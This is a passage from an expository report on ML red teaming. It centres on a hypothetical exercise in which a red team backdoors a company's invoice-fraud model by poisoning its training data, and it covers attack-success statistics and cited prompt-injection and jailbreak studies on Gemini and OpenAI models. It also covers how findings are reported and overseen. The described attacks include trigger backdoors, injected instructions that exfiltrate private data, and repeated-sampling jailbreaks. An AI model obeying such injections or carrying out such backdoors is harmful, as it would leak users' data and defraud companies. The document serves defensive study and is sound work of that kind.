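The slide by Brunner and colleagues gives the data provider's purpose as "qualitative data on effectiveness of defenses", and qualitative data suits the way red teams work.

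A red team that spends weeks on each exercise completes only a few a year. It chooses targets because they are important or look vulnerable, so they don't represent all the company's systems. It also adapts to whatever it finds. If the stolen account in the invoice exercise had not had access to the training records, the team would have looked for another account. The team has to adapt to imitate a criminal well, but this means its results can't be reported as a survey.

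A single exercise can still prove that something is possible. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this use of red teaming an "existence proof" and distinguish it from measurement. If the invoice company believed that its alerts protected the training data, one exercise was enough to disprove that.

Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that when a model produces harmful content, the team may not know how often the same prompt would work, why it worked, or whether everyone would agree that the answer was harmful. Because of this uncertainty, the team sent its prompts to the image generator 50 times. Fifty pictures can show a pattern of depicting bosses as men, which a single picture of a male boss does little to prove.

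### How much does a detection rate tell you?

Managers will want a number anyway, such as a detection rate. If the invoice company's ML red team runs eight exercises of five stages each, and the blue team detects 12 of the 40 stages, the detection rate is 30%.

With so few stages, the underlying rate could be quite different. A 95% Wilson interval gives a range of rates that fit the data reasonably well:

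(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, 0.3; n is the number of stages, 40; and z is 1.96, the standard value for 95% confidence. The result is 0.318 ± 0.137, or about 18% to 45%. If the blue team detected 16 stages the following year, the rate would rise to 40%, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Even this interval is too narrow, because the formula treats the 40 stages as independent. Stages of one exercise share the same red teamers, often the same stolen account, and perhaps the same analyst on duty. An analyst who misses the first stage may well miss the next for the same reason. If the 40 stages contained only as much information as 20 independent ones, the interval would widen to about 15% to 52%.

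The company also has to decide what counts as a detection and what counts as a stage. In the invoice exercise, an alert fired two hours after the red team opened the training records, so the blue team detected one stage out of five, or 20%. But the analyst read the alert only after the red team had altered the records. If a detection has to come in time to prevent the next stage, the rate is zero. The scheduled retraining was arguably the company's own action rather than a stage of the attack, and leaving it out would raise the 20% to 25%.

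A better defence can also leave fewer stages to count. If the analyst had removed the intruder at hour 10, the last three stages would not have happened, and the detection rate would have risen from one in five (20%) to one in two (50%). That rate would still not show the important fact that the attack failed. For a small team, a list of the stages the blue team missed, with the reason for each, is more useful than a percentage.

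### What happens when an attacker can try again?

An *attack success rate* is the share of attempts at an attack that succeed. A low rate can be misleading, because attackers can often repeat an attempt at little cost. If an attack on a chatbot works 2% of the time, each attempt fails with probability 0.98. The probability that 100 independent attempts all fail is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the probability of at least one success is:

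1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

An attacker who needs only one success therefore has an 87% chance of succeeding. If the company blocks an account after ten suspicious messages, the chance falls to about 18%, although the model is no better at resisting the attack. An attacker with ten accounts would again have an 87% chance, so the company would also need to notice when several accounts are doing the same thing.

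The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same 2% chance of success. An average of 2% could also mean that one prompt in 50 always works and the other 49 never do. In that case, repeating a prompt doesn't help, and the attacker needs to find the one that works. Chouldechova and colleagues observed a related effect when they varied how random a model's answers were. The average success rate of a single attempt stayed at about 20%, except at the most random settings. But as the answers became more random, more prompts went from almost no chance of success to a small one, and the share that worked at least once in 49 attempts rose. The team should therefore record the prompt and result of every attempt, because the average alone doesn't show how success varies between prompts.

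### Reusing old attacks

The simplest use of an attack record is to repeat the attack. Whenever the invoice company changes its model or database, the red team can alter a copy of the records in the same way and check whether the fix still works.

Google has a much larger system for recording attacks on Gemini in Gmail, Docs and its other office products. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes a central catalogue of attacks from four sources: human red teamers, automated tools, outside researchers who receive rewards, and public reports. Staff reproduce each new attack, check whether the catalogue already includes it, label its technique and impact, and assign it to an owner.

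Google then uses a tool called Simula to generate variants of the attack. What happens next depends on the defence:

- For an urgent threat, staff can change a setting or add a rule that blocks a particular pattern, which is faster than retraining a model.
- They retrain the machine-learning filters on some of the variants and keep others back to test them.
- Where a language model acts as the filter, they rewrite its instructions.
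- They also train Gemini itself to ignore malicious instructions and continue with the user's request.

Afterwards Google runs the same simulated attacks with the defence on and with it off. This is a good way to measure a defence, because little else changes between the two runs. Gavish reports that the new workflow has increased synthetic data production by 75%, but gives no figure for how many more attacks the defences now stop.

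A small company can use its records in much the same way. The invoice exercise has already suggested a detection rule, an alert for any change to an invoice after payment. The red team could also produce several hundred variants of its altered records, use most of them to train a filter that looks for suspicious patterns before each retraining, and keep the rest to test the filter.

Old attacks become less useful as tests once attackers adapt, however. A gang that learned about the new alert could stop editing paid invoices and instead set up a small business, sell the company pencils, and put the trigger on genuine invoices. Once the company had paid them, these invoices would become training data without anyone altering them. If the red team only repeated its original attack, the alert would fire every time, and the company would remain confident in it without learning that it missed the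 new method.

*AutoPI* (2026), a paper on automated prompt injection, also argues that as models improve, a fixed collection of attacks increasingly measures how outdated those attacks are. It cites a study of 12 defences, most of which had originally reported near-zero attack success rates. Against attackers who adapted to them, most of the defences failed over 90% of the time. A record of old attacks is therefore useful for checking that old weaknesses have not returned, but it is weak evidence that a system is secure.

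### Repeated rounds of breaking and fixing

One response is a *break-fix cycle*, in which a red team attacks a system, other staff fix what it finds, and the red team attacks again. Microsoft used this method on its Phi-3 language models, covering many kinds of harm. Microsoft's summary of the team's work also includes measurement in each round. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that a fix may introduce new risks, which is another reason to repeat the attacks. The cycle is meant to make an attack cost more than it is worth. They don't expect it to produce a perfectly secure model.

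Google DeepMind published much more detailed results for Gemini in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The model had simulated access to a user's email or calendar, and the user asked it to summarise an email or event in which an attacker had placed malicious text. The attack succeeded if the model used one of its tools to send the attacker private information from earlier in the conversation, such as a fictional passport number. Against an undefended version of Gemini 2.0, a highly successful attack cost less than $10 to create.

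The researchers automatically generated thousands of successful attacks. They paired each one with a correct response, in which the model ignored the malicious text and did what the user had asked. They then trained Gemini 2.5 on these pairs. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool, so that the calendar tests would show whether the training also worked for a tool it hadn't covered. They then created new attacks against the trained model with three methods. TAP and Actor-Critic use language models to rewrite the attack in ordinary language, while Beam Search adds random-looking text.

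| Tool and method | Success against Gemini 2.0 | Success against Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues describe this as an average reduction of about 47%, meaning that the six rates fell by an average of 47 percentage points. The reductions varied widely. Training almost eliminated the attacks with random-looking text but barely affected TAP in the calendar tests.

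The researchers had also tried old attacks, designed for Gemini 2.0, on the new model. Their success rate fell from 92% to 18%. The researchers acknowledge that they would have overestimated the model's security if they had stopped there. The 94.6% in the calendar test better indicates what a determined attacker could do to the model by itself, although the public version of Gemini has further safeguards.

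In the calendar test, adding a prompt warning against revealing private information helped more than training did. The warning cut TAP's success against Gemini 2.5 from 94.6% to 6.2%. The same warning had held TAP to 10.8% against the older model, so most of the improvement came from the warning. The drawback is that users sometimes want an assistant to pass on private information, for instance to a travel agent.

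By 2026 companies were automating more of the cycle. *PIPETTE* (2026) describes combining automated red teaming with training on the attacks it finds as common industry practice. OpenAI used automated red teaming to find and fix weaknesses in its browser agent, according to its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). In July 2026 the company described GPT-Red, a model it had trained to attack other models.

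*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained the attacker and several defending models at the same time. The attacker earned a reward when it caused a real failure, such as getting a defender to send out private data. It earned nothing if it broke the rules of the test, for instance by changing a file that a real attacker couldn't reach. The defenders earned rewards for resisting the attack and completing their original task, since a model that refused all work would be secure but useless. As the defenders improved, the attacker had to find new methods.

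OpenAI has used increasingly strong predecessors of GPT-Red to train each of its production models since GPT-5.2. One type of attack, which shows a model text that imitates its own reasoning, succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Hacker News (2026). Much else probably changed between those models, so GPT-Red may not account for the whole drop. The figures are OpenAI's own, and Wallace and colleagues concede that robustness "remains far from solved".

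Google's and OpenAI's experiments are very large-scale adversarial tests. They can produce meaningful percentages because a computer can repeat an attack thousands of times under the same conditions. The invoice exercise can't produce such percentages, but it revealed a gap in the company's response that no success rate would show. A company needs both kinds of data and should report them separately.

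### Why success rates are hard to compare

OpenAI reports that GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of a set of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers. GPT-Red could try an attack on the target, look at the result and revise the attack before submitting it, so these figures alone don't show that it is more than six times as good. In the same test, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it had to produce a single attack, and better when it could query the target. Comparing GPT-Red with people requires knowing how many attempts each side had and what feedback it received.

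The 84% also measures something different from the 94.6% in the Gemini test. OpenAI counted the scenarios in which GPT-Red found a successful attack. Google DeepMind chose the most successful malicious text and counted the conversations in which it worked. Comparing the two percentages therefore doesn't show whether Gemini or GPT is more secure.

Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft found similar problems in published research on jailbreaks. In one study, the reported success rate was 89% for a new method and 31% for an older one. However, the new method produced 392 answers to each harmful request and used the most promising one, while the older method produced one answer. Even if a single attempt works 1% of the time, the probability that at least one of 392 attempts succeeds is about 98%.

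They then tested repetition alone by putting 160 supposedly harmful requests to a version of Llama 2, without any jailbreak, and collecting 50 answers to each with sampling set to be very random. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% on the same model. The two studies judged answers slightly differently, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but they suggest that some elaborate methods may do little better than asking repeatedly.

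The choice of requests can also distort the measured success rate. The 160 requests in that test included questions about using adult dating apps, which hardly anybody would call dangerous. The authors examined ten requests that were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activity and concluded that only one clearly did, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. The study would count answers to the acceptable requests as successful attacks, even though a model should answer them.

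Then somebody has to judge the answers, and at this scale it is usually another model. Let α be the true success rate. If the judge recognises a share T of real successes and wrongly counts a share F of failures as successes, the reported rate will on average be:

Tα + F(1 − α)

Suppose attacks on two models have the same true success rate, 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. For the first model, the judge recognises 90% of successes but counts 30% of failures as successes, so the reported rate is 60%. For the second, it recognises 76% of successes and counts 16% of failures as successes, so the reported rate is 46%. The second model looks safer only because the judge makes different mistakes about it. This can happen in practice. One group of researchers noticed that their judges often mistook a particular kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one,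 which rarely happened with other models.

Chouldechova and colleagues say a comparison is fair only if the rates measure the same thing and the measurements are accurate. In practice, both teams would have to agree on what counts as success, use requests that represent the same kind of threat, and give attackers the same access and number of attempts. They would also need to combine repeated attempts in the same way and check the judge's decisions separately for each model and each type of attack. Teams often cannot correct a comparison afterwards unless they have kept very detailed records.

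Few companies will arrange all this with a competitor. Comparisons within one company are easier, because a single team can keep the requests, the number of attempts and the judge the same. Google's tests with a defence on and off are close to such a comparison, if somebody also looks for new attacks that get around the defence. The invoice company would do best to compare its model before and after a repair and ignore other companies' percentages.

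### Who may see the records?

A good record contains an attack that works, so anyone who steals the archive gets tested methods for attacking the company, including some for weaknesses that nobody has fixed. Deleting everything at the end of an exercise avoids this risk, but the red team then can't act as a data provider. 5stars217, in *Adversaries sometimes compute gradients*, tells red teams to "stop deleting everything after every engagement", because they will need the data to improve later attacks.

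A company can reduce the risk by dividing each record into two parts. Most security staff can see the affected system, the weakness, the impact and the person responsible for the repair. The attack procedure goes into a restricted file, which the red team shares only with the engineers fixing that product, because they need to reproduce the attack. The company should also log who opens the restricted files.

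The blue team should receive the full record once an exercise is over. Developers need examples of attacks to train a better model, but if they train it on every attack in the archive, rerunning those attacks will show only that the model has learned them. The red team should therefore withhold some attacks from the developers and use them only for testing, much as Shi and colleagues kept the calendar tool out of Gemini's training data.

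Some information doesn't belong in a long-term archive. The invoice record doesn't need to include the staff account's password, and the red team can delete its copy of the original invoice data once the company has restored the records. The trigger should stay in the restricted file until the company is sure that no backup contains a copy of the backdoored model. If someone put such a copy back into service, anybody who had read the trigger could use it.

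Sometimes people outside the company need to see a record. OpenAI's work with GPT-Red included responsible disclosure, which means privately telling the owner of an affected system about a flaw, and The Hacker News reports that new safeguards were in testing. The owner needs enough detail to reproduce the attack, but other organisations can learn from much less. Microsoft's published cases explain the techniques and weaknesses but usually leave out the product's name, so readers can look for the same flaw in their own systems without learning which Microsoft service had it.

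## How does it explain risk to the people who decide?

Few of the people who could pay for repairs will read the logs of the invoice exercise. In the storyteller role that Brunner and colleagues describe, the ML red team turns those logs into an account they can use. At the invoice company, the team has to explain to someone who has never heard of data poisoning how it could cost the company money.

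### What an attack narrative contains

To be useful for a decision, an attack narrative should answer six questions:

- Who was the attacker, and what did they want?
- What did they do at each step?
- What did the defenders see, and when?
- Where could somebody have stopped the attack?
- How would it have harmed the business?
- What does the reader now have to decide?

A vulnerability report usually lists weaknesses separately and ranks them by severity. The invoice company's list would have three entries: staff can edit invoices the company has already paid, alerts can wait a day for an analyst, and nobody checks the invoice records before retraining. Each looks like a moderate problem that could wait until next quarter. The narrative shows that a gang could combine all three to get a fake invoice approved, and that fixing any one of them might stop it.

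The company still needs the list, because a narrative omits whatever the attacker didn't use. If the red team noticed an outdated server on its way to the invoice records but didn't attack it, the server still belongs on the list.

Harm is the hardest part to describe accurately, since the red team stops before causing any. Google Cloud published an account of a red team that took control of an unnamed client's internal domain in less than two days. Ransomware could then have reached more than 90% of the client's systems, including its backup servers. But the team was simulating spies seeking valuable intellectual property, which the client had protected with extra controls and multi-factor authentication. A reader who remembered only the 90% figure would overlook that stronger protection.

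Microsoft's published case studies use a different format. Bullwinkel and colleagues begin each one with the five headings from their attack records and then describe the operation in ordinary prose. None of the headings covers cost or a decision. In the test of automated scams, the impact entry is "User falls victim to a scam", although the team reported no actual victims. A narrative should state which harm the team demonstrated and which it only expects, such as the payment in the invoice exercise.

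### One exercise, three write-ups

According to Fabian's interview with Help Net Security, Google's team sends its results to detection and response teams, the teams that own the targeted systems, and Google's leadership. Each group uses the results for a different purpose.

| Reader | Main question | What the reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and response staff | What did we miss, and why? | Times, accounts, traces in the logs, and the latest moment when a response would have worked |
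| Product owner | What do I have to change? | The weakness, the steps to reproduce it, and a test of the repair |
| Executive | What could this cost, and what are you asking for? | The harm, its likelihood, the price of the repair and the choice to make |

The executives may be the hardest to write for. In *Hacking Google*, a talk about running Google's red team, Friedli counts explaining highly technical findings to executives as one of the subtler challenges of the job. A red teamer who has spent weeks on an exercise will want to explain the clever parts, but a finance director can't check them and doesn't need them to make a decision.

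For the invoice exercise, the blue team already has the two logs side by side. The engineer who looks after the invoice database needs a ticket:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Staff accounts can edit paid invoices that train the fraud model |
| Expected behaviour | Nobody can edit an invoice after payment |
| Actual behaviour | A clerk can edit it, and the next retraining uses the edited version |
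| Steps to reproduce | On the test copy, sign in as a clerk, open a paid invoice, change the description and save |
| Repair | Lock invoices after payment and record corrections as separate entries |
| Done when | The edit fails and an alert fires |

The ticket leaves out the gang and the trigger because the engineer can fix the database without knowing about either. For managers who have five minutes, the team could write a short narrative, here with invented sums of money:

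> Our red team played a fraud gang that wanted us to pay for goods it had never delivered. The team took over an employee's account and, within six hours, found the old invoices we use to train our fraud model to recognise genuine ones. Two hours later our systems raised an alert, but nobody read it for a day. Meanwhile, the team altered some of the invoices so that the model would approve any invoice with a certain mark. An analyst closed the stolen account at hour 36, but the altered invoices stayed in the database. The model was retrained on them at hour 54, and at hour 80 it approved a fake invoice for £40,000. We ended the test before any money moved. We could have stopped the attack by reading the alert sooner, or by restoring the invoices before the retraining. We are asking for £10,000 to lock invoices after payment.

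The narrative doesn't name the analyst. Blaming one person would distract readers from the queue and make the blue team less willing to share its records next time.

The finance director gets one sentence:

> Our red team got the fraud model to approve a fake £40,000 invoice, and we need £10,000 to close the gap it used.

A narrative can also help people who weren't involved in the exercise. Fabian says Google applies the lessons to every product that could benefit, as well as the one it attacked. For example, the staff who run the stock-forecasting model would probably never see a ticket about the invoice database, but they might read the narrative.

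### Do narratives bring attention and money?

Fabian was asked about findings that have no simple fix when he credited attack narratives with bringing more visibility and investment to ML safety. Narratives may be especially useful for such findings. If a language model can't reliably tell instructions from data, no engineer can close the ticket, and somebody has to be persuaded to pay for research. In 2026, Fabian and Rosenblatt made the broader claim that the narratives inform Google's product development and security spending as well as its research.

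Neither account compares budgets before and after a narrative, or names a control that Google paid for because of one. Fabian and Crisp reported "early indications" that Google's investment in AI expertise for its simulations was highly successful, but their examples were of weaknesses found and attacks anticipated, not of increased funding. The claim that narratives lead to more spending is plausible, but it comes from the head of the team that writes them. A rise in Google's spending wouldn't prove it, because companies had many other reasons to spend more on AI security after ChatGPT came out.

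A company could test the claim fairly easily. It could choose half its findings at random, add a narrative to those tickets, and count how many findings in each half it had repaired after six months.

A story alone may not be enough, because even if it persuades an executive to approve a repair, an engineer still has to find time to make it. Black Hat MEA's *Red teaming increasing focus and business value remediation program*, the abstract of a conference talk about Google's approach, says that red teams often document their findings well, but most of their suggestions get stuck in other teams' growing backlogs. Google responded with a dedicated programme for getting findings fixed.

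### What research says about stories and statistics

Researchers have run many experiments on whether stories persuade people better than other kinds of message, mostly about health. Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, combined 14 studies in which people received a single message, either as a story or as plain exposition. The stories were more persuasive immediately afterwards, by d = 0.14. This measure, Cohen's d, is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which describes how widely individual scores vary. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the probability that a randomly chosen reader of the story is more persuaded than a randomly chosen reader of the exposition is:

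Φ(d/√2) = Φ(0.10) ≈ 0.54

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Without any effect the probability would be 0.50, so the advantage is small. The effect was about the same (d = 0.16) at later measurements, taken on average two months after the message.

Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives on beliefs, attitudes, intentions*, found larger effects. Exposure to a narrative had a correlation of 0.17 with matching beliefs and 0.19 with matching attitudes. However, Oschatz and Marker point out that this review also included comparisons between a narrative and no message or an unrelated one. A red team is choosing between a story and another kind of report, so the earlier, smaller figure is more relevant.

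Stories seem to affect what people intend to do more reliably than what they believe. Oschatz and Marker found that stories had a small advantage in changing intentions (d = 0.16), but found almost no immediate difference in beliefs (d = 0.02). *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence on beliefs, attitude, and intention* (2015) also found narrative evidence stronger for intentions, and statistical evidence for beliefs. The two reviews disagree about attitudes. If the pattern holds for executives, a good story could make a finance director more willing to approve £10,000 without giving them a better idea of how likely the fraud is.

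Whether a story or statistics persuade better also depends on the subject. *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a review of 61 papers, found that anecdotes are more persuasive when people are emotionally engaged, for example because a threat is severe, concerns health or affects them personally, and that statistics are more persuasive when the threat is mild, doesn't concern health or affects somebody else. Invoice fraud isn't a health issue, and the company would bear the loss rather than the finance director personally, so the numbers may persuade the director better than the story. A hospital's red team that altered a model for checking medicine doses would have more reason to rely on a story.

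It is less clear whether the team should make a film. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* (2015) combined 25 studies with 9,330 participants and found significant effects for audio and video stories but not for printed ones. Oschatz and Marker found a larger immediate effect for print (0.23) than for audio and video (0.08), although the difference could be due to chance. A written narrative costs much less, so a red team might as well start with one.

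The best argument for stories may be that people remember them. Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2024), in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, found that the effect of a statistic on people's beliefs faded by 73% within a day, compared with 32% for a story. In the main experiment, described in a 2022 version of the paper, 985 people estimated the chance that a randomly chosen review of a product was positive. For one product they learned how many reviews in a sample were positive, for another they read about a single customer's experience, and for a third they learned nothing more. Graeber and colleagues asked for estimates immediately and again the next day:

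| Information | Average change in estimate at once | Average change remaining a day later | Recalled its type and whether it was positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic | 20.6 percentage points | 5.6 points | 27% |
| Story | 18.3 percentage points | 12.3 points | 61% |

The statistic had slightly more effect at first, but by the next day the story had more than twice as much. Executives often hear about a finding weeks before they set a budget, so the difference could matter a great deal to a red team. The participants had little reason to care about imaginary products, though, and a finance director could look up the number again.

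### How a good story can mislead

People may also remember a story at the expense of better evidence. Wainberg, Kida and Smith (2010) gave accounting decision makers an anecdote and more informative statistics that contradicted it, and found that the decision makers ignored the statistics or gave them too little weight. In *The impact of anecdotal data in regulatory audit firm inspection reports*, Wainberg, Kida and colleagues (2013) raised a concern about inspection reports, which closely resemble red-team reports. Inspectors describe in detail the deficiencies they found in an audit firm's work, and readers may not adequately consider how many audits the inspectors examined. Similarly, an executive who reads ten alarming pages about the invoice model can't tell from them whether the red team attacked three systems that year or thirty.

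Even a writer who tries to be neutral can influence the decision. In *Can narrative help people engage with and understand information without being persuasive?*, Freeman, Tanase and colleagues (2024) gave 1,309 people the same facts about a fictional drug, either as bullet points or as a journalist's investigation on behalf of a friend with the disease. The researchers avoided emotional language and balanced the benefits and risks. Readers found the story a little more engaging and remembered slightly more of it. They did not rate it as more persuasive, but those who read the story were more opposed to licensing the drug (d = 0.18), perhaps because small differences in wording made the risks more noticeable.

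An attack narrative has a further problem, because it describes a path that worked. Suppose that a real gang has a 50% chance of taking over a suitable account, a 40% chance of then altering the records unnoticed, a 50% chance that nobody repairs them before the retraining, and a 50% chance that the model then approves the invoice. The probability that the whole attack succeeds is:

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05

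So 19 out of 20 attempts would fail, though a reader who has just followed one success from hour 0 to hour 80 may find that hard to believe. The reader may also forget the other paths. The gang might do better by telephoning a clerk, and protecting the training data would not prevent that.

The usual answer is to pair the narrative with estimates of frequency, cost and uncertainty. If the gang could get 15 invoices of £40,000 paid before anyone noticed, a successful attack would cost £600,000. Suppose the chance that any gang tries this in a given year is somewhere between 2% and 20%. The expected loss per year is the chance of an attempt, times the chance that it succeeds, times the cost:

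- Low estimate: 0.02 × 0.05 × £600,000 = £600
- High estimate: 0.20 × 0.05 × £600,000 = £6,000

The £10,000 repair would pay for itself in less than two years on the high estimate, but would take almost 17 on the low one. All the inputs are guesses, and the estimates differ tenfold because no one knows much about how often gangs attack fraud models. The calculation is still useful because it changes the argument for the repair. Locking paid invoices would also stop a dishonest clerk from altering them to hide a theft. That crime is much more common than backdooring a model, so it may be a better reason to spend the money.

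Readers may not use a number just because it appears beside a story. *Vaccine communication*, a review article, describes an experiment in which messages about HPV, a virus that can cause cancer, made people feel more at risk when they combined a story with statistics than when they used either alone. The experiment doesn't show that the combination made people's estimates more accurate. In *Stories vs Statistics*, Wainberg (2018) found that a decision aid designed to encourage scientific judgement reduced managers' bias towards anecdotes. A red team could do something similar by asking executives to consider how many systems it tested, and how many attacks failed, before they read the narrative.

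The red team can also choose its stories more fairly. Freeman and colleagues describe a study in which participants learned that a heart operation helped 75% of patients. Those who then read three accounts of success and one of failure chose the operation more often than those who read one of each. If two of the invoice company's eight exercises reached their goal, an annual presentation that described only those two would make the company's defences seem weaker to the executives than they are. The presentation should also include some of the attacks that the defenders stopped.

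Graeber and colleagues found a way to make a statistic itself last longer. When they asked people to imagine a typical review while reading the number, it had more influence the next day. For the invoice company, the typical attempt is one that fails, so the team could describe an analyst closing the stolen account before the gang finds the records. A fuller note to the finance director might then read:

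> Our red team got the fraud model to approve a fake £40,000 invoice. We know of no gang that has done this to a company like ours, and we think most attempts would end with a closed account and no loss. Locking paid invoices would cost £10,000 and would also stop ordinary tampering, which is our main reason for asking.

This is less exciting than the original sentence, and the director may be more inclined to refuse, but they will at least be responding to the right request.

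### What companies publish and what they withhold

Outsiders see only a small, selective part of this storytelling. Fabian and Crisp's report explains attacks through invented examples with titles such as "Angler's Luck", each with one paragraph on the attack and one on its impact. Microsoft describes real cases but does not name the products. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) examines six exercises, most of them by AI companies, using public reports and news stories, and notes that industry teams do not disclose all their methods. Researchers can learn more through interviews. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) draws on 26 of them, and on observation at three public events.

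Companies have good reasons to keep red-team findings secret, such as weaknesses they haven't fixed and clients who expect confidentiality. They may also want to avoid embarrassment, and readers usually can't tell which reason applies. Published cases are not a representative sample, because an attack is easier to publish once it has been fixed than while it still works. The number of published cases is therefore a poor guide to how often red teams succeed or how often companies fix what they find.

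Publicity can also affect the tone. Google's red teamers appear in *Hacking Google*, a six-part documentary series made by the company. A week after the 2023 report came out, Venables (2023) published an interview about it in *The Prompt* with Royal Hansen, another Google security executive. The interview summarises the report's lessons accurately, then moves on to Google's AI principles and Gmail's success at blocking spam. It gives no details of a real exercise, although Hansen mentions that by 2023 the AI Red Team had already worked with Trust and Safety to prevent content abuse. Google Cloud's story about the unnamed client also has a commercial purpose, since Google sells red-team exercises.

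A company that publishes its own mistakes is more convincing. In Sigma Computing's *Hack your company before someone else does*, a defender at the software company describes how the blue team thought it had expelled the red team, until two phishing emails arrived from inside the company. The red team still had a token, a stored proof of sign-in, for one employee's Google Workspace account. One email imitated a conversation that included the author, and the other sent staff to an internal page where the red team had posted a malicious "patch". The author shares only the lessons the company is "comfortable sharing", but one of them, to reset the sessions for every application after an intrusion, is specific enough for any blue team to use.

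If the invoice company wants to publish its own story, it should finish the internal version first. The communications staff can then remove the trigger and the names of systems, and the red team can check that the public version still includes the alert that nobody read for a day.

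## Who authorises, limits and oversees its work?

Without permission, much of what the red team does in the invoice exercise would be a crime in most countries. Someone with authority over the systems therefore has to approve the exercise in advance and set written limits, called the rules of engagement, on what the team may target and do.

The head of security can probably approve the account takeover alone. The model's owner and the finance director should both agree before the team alters the training records, because from hour 54 until the team restores the old model, a backdoored model checks every genuine invoice the company receives. If either refuses, the team can poison a copy of the model instead. That keeps real payments safe, but nobody will learn whether the staff would have noticed altered records in the live database.

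### What Google's red teams may not do

Google's AI Red Team has few restrictions on what it can target inside the company, but strict rules on how it behaves. Fabian and Rosenblatt give several examples.

The team may attack only systems, services and devices that Alphabet, Google's parent company, fully owns and manages. Google can't consent to an attack on a supplier's systems or an employee's own phone, so the rule helps keep the team within the law and protects those who haven't agreed to be attacked. It also rules out some realistic attack routes. The criminal group TeamPCP, for example, reached AI systems through widely used software that its victims hadn't written. A red team can partly make up for this by assuming that an attacker has already compromised a supplier. It puts a harmless file where the supplier's malicious update would have arrived and starts the exercise from there.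 The company learns what such an attacker could do inside its systems, but not how hard it would be to get in.

The same rule would restrict the red team more at a company that owns fewer of the systems it uses. The invoice company may rent its accounting software and run its model on a cloud provider's machines. Before the red team tests anything beyond the company's own accounts and settings, somebody has to read the providers' terms on security testing and, where necessary, ask for permission.

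Google's red teamers also can't coerce, bribe or threaten anyone. This protects colleagues, who would otherwise have to keep working with people who had frightened or tempted them. Real criminals do bribe employees, and under this rule the red team can't test how many would accept. It can still test what would happen after a bribe by playing a bribed clerk, if the company gives it a clerk's ordinary access.

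The ban on touching real customer data also makes tests somewhat less realistic. A real mailbox may hold ten years of receipts, newsletters and family correspondence, and an AI assistant may behave differently when searching through all that than it does in a synthetic account. Training-data extraction is especially hard to test under the ban, since a successful attack on a model trained on customers' messages would recover those messages. A safer test is to add invented records to the training data before the model is trained, then try to extract those.

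In an earlier post about its classic red team, Google says that senior engineers oversee every exercise. The team may give up realism to document each action, obey the law and keep sensitive data under proper oversight. These precautions will make it slower than some of the attackers it imitates, so a company shouldn't use an exercise's timeline to predict how long a real attack would take.

### Who does the team answer to?

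A red team's findings can embarrass the people who control its budget. If the team reports to the manager of a product it attacks, that manager may steer it towards easy targets or ask it to soften its report just before a launch.

In 2022, an AI Red Team Board governed Microsoft's red team, according to Tech Brew. Its members were executives from different parts of the company, which would have made it hard for any one product manager to control the team. It is unclear whether the board still exists. In 2023, Microsoft also described a joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI, which reviewed new models before release once they reached capability thresholds the two companies had agreed on.

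More recently, Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* has described a central oversight process that checks before release whether a product's risks have been "appropriately addressed". The 2026 edition records nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI features and products between July 2025 and June 2026, and more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses. The AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025. The periods overlap by only six months, and one operation can cover several products, but most products seem to go through review without an operation of their own. The people who choose the red team's targets therefore have a lot of influence over what Microsoft finds out.

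Bullwinkel and colleagues leave the fixes to product teams, which helps Microsoft's red team stay independent. If its members also wrote the fixes, they would later have to attack their own work, and they might hesitate to report a weakness that would take them months to fix. But the red team then depends on engineers who have other work to do. Google's red teams had the same problem when their findings got stuck in other teams' backlogs.

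The arrangement also leaves open who decides when the red team thinks a weakness should stop a launch and the product manager thinks it is tolerable. A sensible rule is that only someone who would have to answer for the loss can accept a risk, and that the red team can take a disagreement to a person senior to both sides. The red team shouldn't have the final say, because it knows a lot about attacks and much less about what the product is worth. The product manager shouldn't have it either, because they may have promised customers a launch date.

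### One finding, from report to retest

Suppose the invoice company's red team reports that staff accounts can edit paid invoices. The security department records the finding and assigns it to the manager of the invoice database, whose engineers can change the software. She suspends the model's retraining that afternoon, which costs almost nothing and gives her time to ask the finance director for the £10,000.

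If the director refuses, he accepts the risk, and he should do so in writing, with his reasons and an expiry date, perhaps six months away. The database manager shouldn't accept it for him, because the fraud losses would come out of his budget. The note could also name an event that would reopen the question early, such as the first report of a gang poisoning another company's fraud model. Without a date or an event, an accepted risk tends to go unreviewed long after everyone who understood it has left.

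If the director pays for the fix, the engineers lock invoices after payment and retry the steps in the ticket. The edit fails and an alert fires, so they mark the work as done. The red team then repeats the original steps, which no longer work, and looks for other ways to get the same result. It finds that a monthly import from an old accounting system still overwrites paid invoices without raising an alert. The finding stays open until the engineers have blocked the import too. If the engineers' own check had been enough to close the finding, they would probably have closed it a month earlier with the weakness still there.

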